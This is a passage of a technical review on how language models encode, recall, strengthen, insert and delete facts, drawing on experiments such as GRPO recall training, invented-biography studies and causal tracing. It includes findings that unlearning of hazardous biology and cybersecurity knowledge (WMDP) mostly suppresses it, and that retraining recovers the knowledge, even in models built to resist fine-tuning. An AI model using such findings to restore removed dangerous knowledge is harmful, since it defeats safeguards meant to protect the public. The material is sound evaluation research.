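Calderon and colleagues ran their content and access tests on 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they could not recall 26–34% of the facts without written reasoning, and 11–12% even with it, so recall limited them more than encoding did. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of errors came from facts that the model encoded but could not recall.

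Rare facts were also often encoded but not directly recalled. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group but only 63.3% in the rare group.

Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the scoring, because a model needs to pass only one of the two content tests but all four access tests. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts but recalling only 66%, although every test was equally hard. The same scoring can turn a small difference between popular and rare facts into a large one. The content tests also supply about a hundred words of context. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess from that context, but it may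 still have helped.

The results for reversed questions do not depend on this scoring rule. GPT-5 had a direct recall rate of 82.9% when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice versions, however, reversed questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could recognise answers they could not produce, as the access view predicts.

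Written reasoning also helped most with facts that the models encoded. With it, the models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts that had failed the content tests. None of these questions required multi-step deduction, so Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps the model find what it has stored.

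### Strengthening recall with reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on strengthening comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning. The models gave five answers to each training question, and a larger model marked each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turned each mark r into an advantage:

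A = (r − mean of the five marks) / (standard deviation of the five marks)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in five is correct, it has an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer has −0.5. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, they get the same mark and the model learns nothing from that question.

Yang and colleagues removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so that the models could not succeed by memorising the training answers. They found likely matches with a similarity search and had a language model check each one. The table gives accuracy in per cent on PopQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the reference answers. Rejection fine-tuning trains on correct answers that the model itself produces, and refreshes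 them as the model changes.

| Test and model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 46.39 |
| Natural Questions, OLMo | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 36.91 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 34.12 |
| PopQA, Llama | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 31.44 |
| PopQA, OLMo | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 27.48 |
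| PopQA, Qwen | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 22.27 |

Across the three models and four tests, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of about 27% relative to the starting point. Without SimpleQA, a deliberately hard test on which training barely helped, the average is about 36%. The gains also carried over from one set of questions to another. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 34.64% to 49.61% on Natural Questions.

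A rank-one edit strengthens one fact at one key, but this training strengthened many facts that were absent from its data. It must therefore have changed something those facts share, and a better route for retrieving them would fit.

The pattern of successes supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues grouped the Natural Questions items that each model had got wrong by how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples before training. Training repaired about 52% of the errors where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% where it had appeared at least 65 times. It still repaired 6–13% where the right answer had never appeared.

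After training, a model produced the right answer at least once in one or two attempts as often as it had in 16 or 32 attempts before training. With 256 attempts, the gap between the trained and untrained models was much smaller. The untrained model could already produce most of the right answers, but with a low probability.

The hardest training questions helped most. Questions that the model had failed in all 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the model already answered reliably. The model attempted each question only 40 times during training, so progress on other questions probably contributed to many of its eventual right answers.

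On SimpleQA, the method failed because there were too few correct answers to reward. Llama's score fell from 5.43% to 4.74%, and the other two models' scores each changed by less than one percentage point. On Natural Questions, accepting only exact matches with the reference answer caused a similar shortage, and Llama's score rose only to 32.12%.

### The training method matters as well as the operation

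Supervised fine-tuning on the same facts left Llama slightly worse on Natural Questions, but on PopQA it came close to reinforcement learning for all three models. The size of the effect therefore depends on the training method and the questions as well as on the operation, so someone who had tried only fine-tuning and tested it only on Natural Questions would have concluded that strengthening hardly works.

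One likely reason for the difference is that supervised fine-tuning trains on the right answer whether or not the model already stores the fact. When the model doesn't store it, this training is inserting, and the analysis by Ghosal and colleagues suggests that training on poorly stored facts can damage access to other facts. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers the model has produced itself, so it favours facts the model can already access. Comparing reinforcement learning for strengthening with fine-tuning for inserting is therefore partly a comparison of how the two methods choose which answers to train on.

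Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated the two more cleanly. They trained a model on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text, so it had probably not seen those facts. They tested it on questions that used different relations and whose subject and answer often appeared together. The model had answered every question in both groups wrong three times in a row.

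Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and to 7.05% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions reached 0.96% and 0.64%. These low fine-tuning scores suggest that chance explains little of the gain from reinforcement learning, although a model that has missed a question three times may answer it correctly on a fourth try without having improved.

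Most of the benefit came from repeatedly training on fresh answers. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.40% when it trained on a single batch of its own correct answers, and 9.62% when it regenerated those answers throughout training. The higher score is statistically indistinguishable from that of reinforcement learning. Penalising wrong answers added little. Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap between rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Natural Questions, but their version of rejection fine-tuning refreshed the answers less often, which may explain the difference.

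Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of base models with those of reasoning models for a statement, such as "Code 57.95 refers to urinary catheter replacement", and for the matching question. The vectors for statements stayed similar, while those for questions diverged. We would expect this if training changed how models retrieve facts and left the facts unchanged. But the published reasoning models had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Two vectors can also be similar overall and still differ in the part that matters.

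### Low-probability answers may be guesses

The case for strengthening as access assumes that a rare right answer comes from a stored fact, but it could also come from luck. Suppose a model has no idea which of 50 countries a village is in and picks one evenly at random. The chance that it names the right one at least once in 256 attempts is

1 − (49/50)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994

The narrowing gap at 256 attempts is therefore weak evidence that the untrained model held the facts. Correct guesses are also a problem in training, because the model gets the same reward for guessing the village's country correctly as for remembering it. Rewarding that guess teaches the model an answer it did not hold, so training has inserted the fact by trial and error.

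Luck explains the gains on test questions less well. For a model's most likely answer to change from wrong to right on a question it never trained on, the model needs some information that distinguishes the two. Yang and colleagues also tried taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model. This selects the answer the model was already most likely to give, and it helped only slightly, so training must have changed which answers were most likely.

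The information could instead be a hint about the fact, as when a surname suggests a birthplace. A model that made better use of such hints would score higher without recalling anything. Testing the trained models on invented people with realistic names would help settle this, because the names can provide hints but the models have no stored facts about these people.

### Where new facts go

If inserting adds content, we should see new content appear while the access routes stay the same. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in a small transformer trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer.

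Early in training, the model learned which answers were common, then stopped improving for a long time. During this plateau, it learned to attend to the person's name. To test whether the plateau lasted because this attention pattern was still forming, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already learned the task, and the plateau disappeared. In this setting, the model formed the routes to the facts before it learned the individual facts.

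They then continued training on a new set of people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of its knowledge about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns stayed nearly the same. A tiny network with an MLP layer and no attention lost old associations in a similar way when it learned new ones. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that learning new facts mainly changes the memories in the MLPs.

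That evidence supports the view well, although part of it is indirect. Attention patterns show which tokens a model attends to but not what information it copies from them, so the copying could have changed unnoticed. The new people also had the same six attributes as the old ones, so the model already had every route it needed.

Other experiments have found that attention does change. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) measured how much a model attends to a person's name as it starts to produce a fact about them. Training on new facts disturbed this attention, and adding a small number of known facts late in training restored it. This is close to what the one-layer analysis predicts. The disturbance could help explain why learning new facts can make a model less accurate on old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*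 (2026), accuracy on other facts fell by about 15 percentage points as a model learned new ones.

### New facts also need routes

A new fact is of little use if the model cannot retrieve it. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented film casts. To find which weight changes supplied the new facts, they ran each original model with fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen words or in chosen parts of the network. If the original model then names the right co-star, the swapped weights are enough to supply the new fact.

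Swapping in the new weights at the first actor's name and at the final word before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while swapping them in everywhere else recovered almost none. Nief and colleagues call these two routes enrichment, where the model adds the co-star's identity while processing the actor's name, and recall, where it retrieves the co-star just before answering. In some cases either route was enough on its own.

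To separate the new facts from the skill of using them, another version of each model was trained on sentences of the same form that lacked those facts. In Gemma and Llama, recall worked when most of the attention came from this version, but the matrix that writes attention's output into the residual stream and the MLPs in the last layers had to come from the model that had learned the facts. The inserted facts needed suitable attention as well as new content, and some of the fact-specific change was in attention's own weights. Equating attention with routes and MLPs with content is therefore too simple.

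A model may be able to access a fact when asked for it directly but not when it needs the fact to answer a different question. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts that the models had rarely known beforehand. In one example, the model learned that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets this gene, and it then had to name the drug that targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Qwen2.5 7B recalled 99.6% of the new biomedical facts when asked directly, but it correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that required combining two of them.

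Dai, Rao and colleagues then tried moving information already inside the model. While the model processed the chained question, they copied its vector for the key name from one layer into another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. Copying a vector from an unrelated fact gave 19.4%, and asking the model to reason in writing gave 39.0%. Across six models and both subjects, copying the key name's vector raised accuracy on chained questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2.

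The copied vector came from the model's own processing of the same question, so the model already contained the missing information. The most helpful vectors were copied from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai, Rao and colleagues suggest that the middle layers do the chaining and that fine-tuning stops once the model can answer direct questions, before the new fact reaches those layers. The 50.4% figure is an upper bound because they chose the layers by checking which ones produced the right answer.

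They also based a training method on this diagnosis. While the model learned the new facts, an extra loss term pulled the middle layer's vector for the name towards the vector from a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama 3.2 models, without reducing direct recall. The method is a kind of strengthening applied to newly learned facts, so inserting a fact that the model can use also involves building access to it.

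### Separating routes from content by layer

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate routes from content within a single answer. They asked Qwen2.5 3B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the vector at the end of the question after each of the model's 36 layers. They use "content" to mean continent information that has already reached this vector, which is narrower than content in the weights.

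The researchers found the content part by averaging the vectors for countries on the same continent. To find the routing part, they compared the vectors for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the difference in continent. What remained mostly indicated which country the question was about. They could then change either part and run the later layers on the result.

The routing part identified the right country at every layer, but changing it had a measurable effect on the answer only from layer 28 onwards. Much of the content had formed by then. At layer 26, the content part matched the right continent for 82.3% of the questions. The model therefore began to represent the answer before it had finished finding the fact.

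Reversing the routing part at layer 32, so that it pointed to China instead of Kenya, moved the later content towards Asia and changed the answer on 15 of 96 questions. Removing the routing part lowered the model's confidence in the right continent but changed none of its answers, and the effect on the later content was too uncertain to confirm. Wei and colleagues conclude that this part can steer retrieval, but they did not show that retrieval depends on it.

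The content part behaved more consistently. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, removing it kept harming the answer through the late layers. A change that Wei and colleagues derived from questions with answers like "Africa" also worked when the model had to reply "African", so the content was more than a preference for one word. The change rarely worked when the answer was an arbitrary code such as "dax".

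Routing mattered at different layers in different models. In Gemma, the effects of routing and content partly overlapped in the middle layers, while in Llama the same tests showed no sustained stretch of layers where routing had an effect. Knowing which layer an operation changes is therefore not enough to tell whether it altered a route or the content.

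## The view that a fact's history matters more than the operation

The one-operation view and the access-versus-content view both treat facts as interchangeable. On a third view, differences between facts matter more than differences between operations. A model may have learned a fact in pretraining or fine-tuning, from one document or thousands, in one wording or many, and alone or in a passage full of other facts. If this history explains most of the outcome, the results of deleting a famous fact and an obscure one should differ more than the results of deleting and overwriting the same fact.

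Almost all the evidence comes from experiments on deleting knowledge. They can show that a fact's history matters a great deal for deletion, but finding out whether history matters more than the operation also requires experiments that vary the operation.

### Which deleted facts came back

Deeb and Roger ran their relearning test on four sets of facts:

- Years: twentieth-century events and their dates, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980.
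- MMLU: questions from the multiple-choice exam, sorted into ten subject areas with little overlap.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, left over from 3,260 after a strict filter for near-duplicates and questions that test skills.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random years of birth.

The main model, Llama 3 8B, had learned the first three sets in pretraining. Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They then tried three deletion methods: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the internal vectors a topic produces in certain layers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell by no more than 5%.

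Gradient difference and RMU cut accuracy on the pretrained facts more than training on wrong answers did. Retraining on some of the deleted facts then brought the others back, with a recovery rate above 88% for every method on all three pretrained sets. On Years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing among four options, but retraining still recovered the deleted dates. They also recovered facts from a model whose makers had trained it to resist fine-tuning, although this took a wider search over training settings.

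The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survives, because a model with no knowledge still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining and the model with deleted facts scores 70.4%, which gives a rate of 88%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the rate to about 83%, which still means the deletion mostly suppressed the facts.

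For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy at best after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed the facts. RMU did not remove them, since most of the birthdays came back after retraining.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays. A reviewer asked whether any names appeared twice, and Deeb and Roger found that a few did, with different years of birth. Once they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the facts after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

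The corrected result is the best evidence for the history view. The outcome went from suppression to apparent removal when the facts changed, while the operation, the model and two of the methods stayed the same. But RMU's failure on the same birthdays shows that the method can matter as much as the history.

### Fine-tuned, invented or isolated?

The birthdays differ from the other sets in at least three ways. The model learned them in fine-tuning, they are invented, and nothing else in the model depends on them. Any of these could explain why they were easier to remove.

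Deeb and Roger suspect that the fine-tuning may make shallow changes that later training easily reverses. They tested only one fine-tuned dataset and leave the question open.

The model may store each isolated fact separately, so deletion can remove it cleanly. Or deletion may only seem to remove isolated facts, because the relearning test can miss facts that a deletion has hidden one by one.

In a stress test, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then used gradient difference to delete some of the birthdays, changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts were left unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the deleted birthdays, against 82% on those to keep. Retraining on some of the deleted birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The relearning test can therefore find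 hidden birthdays, which counts against the possibility that ordinary gradient difference had only hidden the facts it seemed to remove. But the stress test suppressed the same kind of fact that ordinary gradient difference had removed, so deleting a fact learned through fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove it.

The idea that isolated facts are easier to remove cleanly is harder to rule out. The Years facts are also fairly isolated, since knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help with the date of a coronation, yet they came back about as fully as the MMLU facts. If isolation were the main cause, we would expect Years to fall between MMLU and the birthdays. But real events have more connections than random birthdays, so a model that knows when Franco died can work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain.

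Researchers can separate invented facts from fine-tuned ones by putting invented facts into pretraining. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The training data also included questions about half of the people, and the models answered questions about the rest with roughly 80% accuracy.

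Krishnan and colleagues then deleted facts by training on the questions alone, and tested the models with questions and biographies to complete. Training the models to answer "I don't know" stopped them from answering the questions, but they still completed at least 98% of the biographies correctly. Gradient ascent did more damage to the biographies. In larger models, though, it blocked the questions more effectively and damaged the biographies less.

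Invented facts can therefore survive deletion when a model learns them in pretraining, so fine-tuning is the more likely explanation for the birthdays. The comparison is indirect, though, because Krishnan and colleagues had no fine-tuned group, ran no relearning test and used tiny models.

### How often the model saw the fact

The same experiment tested frequency by giving one group of invented people ten times as many biographies as the others. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on the employer questions pushed accuracy on those questions below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. On the biographies, however, accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent people. Testing only with questions would have missed this difference. The frequent facts also had more varied wording, because the extra biographies used varied sentence templates.

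For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They then deleted either 100 frequent facts or 100 infrequent ones. The typical frequent fact was at least 100 times as common. For the same loss of general ability, deletion was less effective on the frequent facts. In some cases the model stopped giving the right answer to a question about a frequent fact, but still scored above 99% when asked whether that answer was true or false.

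Frequent facts also tend to have more connections to other knowledge, so frequency alone may not explain the OLMo result. *GONE* (2026) found that commonsense relations, which are common throughout text, were much harder to delete than specific facts from the database Wikidata. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization had little effect on them, while the editing methods AlphaEdit and WISE did somewhat better.

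Part of the frequency effect may come from gradient ascent itself, which starts slowly on answers to which the model gives a high probability. Its first step is a hundred times weaker on a frequent fact with a probability of 0.999 than on a rarer one with a probability of 0.9. A defender of the one-operation view could accept this kind of history effect, because the history only sets the operation's starting point.

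### Popular facts before and after fine-tuning

The starting point cannot be the full explanation, judging by a benchmark that varies both popularity and training stage. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark, DUAL (also called DUET), from 28,600 Wikidata facts that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer questions about. They scored each fact's popularity by counting the Wikipedia links recorded for its subject and object. A larger Llama model's judgements of which facts were prominent agreed with this score about 81% of the time.

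They compared the released model with a copy fine-tuned on all 28,600 facts. They deleted from each model either the least popular or the most popular 5% of the facts about cities. The table shows how much the models' answers overlapped with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every method used the same learning rate.

| Facts and method | Released model: delete | Released model: keep | Fine-tuned copy: delete | Fine-tuned copy: keep |
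|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, before deletion | 0.691 | 0.871 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | 0.476 | 0.717 | 0.350 | 0.931 |
| Rare, gradient difference | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.987 |
| Rare, negative preference optimization | 0.450 | 0.790 | 0.428 | 0.944 |
| Popular, before deletion | 0.766 | 0.871 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Popular, gradient difference | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.220 | 0.760 |
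| Popular, negative preference optimization | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.364 | 0.849 |

In the released model, deletion weakened the rare facts but raised the scores for the popular ones. In the fine-tuned copy, scores fell further for the popular facts than for the rare ones under all three methods. The copy's higher starting scores did not prevent these drops.

The rise in scores for popular facts is strange, because gradient ascent is supposed to make the right answers less likely. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that, for the released model, the deletion in effect acts like more training on familiar material. A more mundane possibility is that the training changed how the model phrased its answers, which would alter a score based on word overlap.

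They conclude that fine-tuning on the facts first makes deletion steadier and preserves 10–50% more of the model's other knowledge. The table supports this for rare facts, where the fine-tuned copy kept roughly 20–30% more. For popular facts, it kept less than the released model, but the released model had not deleted anything. Comparing the two at the same amount of forgetting would be fairer than comparing them at the same learning rate.

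DUAL also does not compare pretrained facts with facts that a model learned only in fine-tuning. Llama already held every fact in the benchmark from pretraining, so fine-tuning strengthened those facts rather than adding new ones. Gradient ascent lowered the fine-tuned copy's scores on rare facts well below the released model's scores, so it did more than undo the strengthening. Gradient difference left them above the released model's scores. Borisiuk and colleagues measured only outputs, so none of these scores distinguishes removal from suppression.

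### Wording and shared passages

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) kept the facts fixed and varied only the training text. They fine-tuned three models on facts about invented people, using a set of 862 facts about 100 individuals and an extended version of TOFU. Each fact appeared in one wording or three, and either alone or in a passage with other facts about the same person.

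They deleted facts by gradient ascent and by a method called task vectors, which treats deleting as inserting in reverse. A copy of the model trains on the unwanted facts until it overfits them, and the developer subtracts the resulting weight change from the original:

θ′ = θ − α(θ_overfit − θ)

where α sets the strength.

To measure selectivity, Wu and colleagues made each deletion gradually stronger and plotted the share of other knowledge remaining against the share of target knowledge remaining. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both fall at the same rate and 1 if the target knowledge disappears with no loss of other knowledge. The table lists the areas for gradient ascent on the 862 facts.

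| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Three wordings for the facts to delete | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings for the facts to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Shared passages, deleting scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Shared passages, deleting everything about some people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
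| Shared passages with one sentence per fact, deleting scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Extra wordings of the facts to be deleted made selective deletion harder, and extra wordings of the other facts usually made it easier. A fact with three wordings also appeared three times as often, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of frequency.

Putting facts in shared passages had a larger effect. When passages mixed facts to delete with facts to keep, gradient ascent damaged both at about the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence restored much of the selectivity, even though the people and facts were the same. Wu and colleagues think that the model learns entangled facts together, perhaps by packing them into its vector for the person's name. Rank-one edits face the same difficulty, because a subject's value carries many facts.

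Even in the favourable cases, deletion damaged the facts meant to be kept. With one wording per fact, Llama gave the right completion an average probability of 0.47 before deletion. When gradient ascent had lowered that average to 0.1 for the target facts, it had also lowered it to 0.16 for the facts to keep. Adding ordinary training on the facts to keep did not change the overall pattern.

How far training has progressed can also matter. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studied grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Deletion was more selective after grokking than earlier in the same training run, because the weight changes needed to delete some examples overlapped less with those that affect the examples to keep.

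The effect of entanglement can also reverse depending on the deletion method. Shah (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored how closely facts were tied to a model's other knowledge and checked which ones leaked after deletion. More entangled facts leaked more when the method trained the model to answer as if it had never read the material, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33. They leaked less under gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original outputs, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 11% of the variation in leakage.

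### Benchmarks that insert facts in order to delete them

In benchmarks such as TOFU, researchers fine-tune the model on invented facts, which lets them control what it has seen. But if fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, a method can do well on TOFU and still only suppress pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on facts from pretraining when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge.

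Other features of TOFU probably make deletion easier. Each fact appears in its own question and answer, in one wording, and the standard task deletes everything about the chosen authors. Wu and colleagues found deletion harder when passages mixed several facts and the targets were scattered among them. In their extended version of TOFU, gradient difference scored about 0.47 on scattered facts from shared passages, and 0.65 to 0.73 when it deleted all the facts about each chosen author. Negative preference optimization's success on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge a model learned from thousands of mixed documents.

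The bias sometimes runs the other way. In Li and colleagues' editing experiments, AlphaEdit preserved far more of the model's other knowledge when deleting pretrained facts than when deleting fine-tuned ones, so a benchmark of fine-tuned facts would have made it look worse than it was. TOFU is also a fair model of some real requests, such as deleting customer records that a company added by fine-tuning.

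We also can't assume that deletion generally removes fine-tuned facts, because the clean reversal comes from one dataset and did not extend to RMU. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of how deleted knowledge can stay in a model and return after training on loosely related text. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning, and its assumptions do not hold for pretraining.

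A better benchmark would mix invented facts into the pretraining text, as Krishnan and colleagues did, at several frequencies and in ordinary passages. Researchers would still know exactly what the model had been trained on, and the facts would have a realistic history. The obstacle is the cost of pretraining a large model for this purpose.

### History and operation together

These experiments all test deletion, so none of them compares the effect of history with the effect of the operation. There are signs that history also matters for strengthening and inserting. Calderon and colleagues found rare facts harder to recall than popular ones even when the model encoded both, which leaves more room for strengthening to help. How well an inserted fact lasts depends partly on how plausible it is. But these findings come from different models, methods and measures, so nobody can combine them to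 tell whether history or the operation explains more.

A direct test would teach one model invented facts in pretraining and another the same facts in fine-tuning, then use a single method to delete, strengthen and overwrite them in both. Hase and colleagues did part of this by applying the same editing methods to several operations, but they did not vary how the model had learned the facts.

Even that experiment could not completely separate a fact's history from the operation, because every operation becomes part of the fact's history. Deeb and Roger had inserted the birthdays by fine-tuning, so their result could equally describe how two operations interact: gradient difference can undo an insertion by fine-tuning, but it has not undone what the model learned in pretraining.

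## Whether the three operations work at the same place in the network

Deleting, strengthening and inserting could share a formula and still require changes in different parts of the network. On a simple version of the access-versus-content view, attention provides access to the content and the MLPs hold it, so inserting should work best in the MLPs, while deleting and strengthening should work best in attention. On the one-operation view, all three should work best in the same place. Hase and colleagues tested the operations side by side in 2023.

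### Causal tracing

They started from causal tracing, the technique Meng and colleagues had used to choose a layer for ROME. It estimates which internal vectors carry a fact by running the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and the probability falls to 0.001.
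3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores the original vectors at one position in a few neighbouring layers.

If the probability recovers, the restored vectors carried information about the fact. As a share of the possible recovery, the tracing effect is

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, for example, their tracing effect would be about 0.54.

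ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J, the model in this study, somewhere between layers 4 and 9. But Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect for many facts peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better in the layers where its tracing effect peaks.

### Five tasks on one model

Hase and colleagues set five tasks, which they illustrate with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

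- Error injection makes "Sweden" more likely. This is overwriting.
- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the university's name.
- Fact erasure makes "Spain" less likely. This is deleting.
- Fact amplification makes "Spain" more likely. This is strengthening.
- Fact forcing makes "Spain" more likely even though noise hides the name. It has little practical use, but it closely matches the set-up of causal tracing.

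GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The researchers used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. For fact erasure they used 489 of these, because the model gave the answers to the other 163 a probability below 0.02, which left little to erase. They edited the MLPs at nine depths with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

They then measured what percentage of the variation in success the choice of layer explained, and how many percentage points the tracing effect added. The table gives the two numbers in that order.

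| Task | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

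Hase and colleagues found that tracing was almost useless for choosing where to overwrite, delete or strengthen a fact. It did no better on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Even for fact forcing, they found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

ROME's average score for error injection was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation behind its 94.7% figure must come from that last layer. The figure is therefore not evidence that each fact has one correct layer. The percentages measure how much the choice of layer matters but don't identify the best layer, so two operations could have identical percentages and different best layers.

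The choice of layer mattered about equally for deleting and strengthening with ROME and MEMIT, but it mattered much more for deleting with fine-tuning. A researcher's conclusion about whether the two operations differ could therefore have depended on which method they used.

Within a single method, deleting a fact across different wordings seems to depend more on the choice of layer than strengthening or overwriting it does. When Hase and colleagues reworded the prompts, the choice of layer explained 53.7% of the variation in ROME's success at deleting, compared with 24.0% for strengthening and 27.9% for overwriting. MEMIT showed the same pattern. The evidence is weak, because the deletion results come from fewer facts and the amount of variation to explain may differ between tasks.

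Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer other than the one where the fact is stored because each layer adds to a running total, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. In GPT-2 XL, they found the same mismatch between where tracing locates a fact and where overwriting it works. Both models are now old and small. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues similarly concluded that deleting knowledge effectively does not require changing one fixed set of weights.

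### Changing the lookup or changing the output

Hase and colleagues mainly judged an edit by the model's answer right after the change. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used harder tests in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and found that where the edit was made mattered much more.

Some researchers separate the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. The lookup parts add attributes, such as the sport an athlete plays, to the subject's vector. Other parts later extract the sport and make the model name it. Causal tracing scores each part by its effect on the final answer, so it can give higher scores to the parts that extract the fact than to those that supply it.

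Guo and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Their first dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other models, so the researchers chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this approach, so they first found the parts of the model that directly affected the answer, and then the MLPs that supplied those parts with information.

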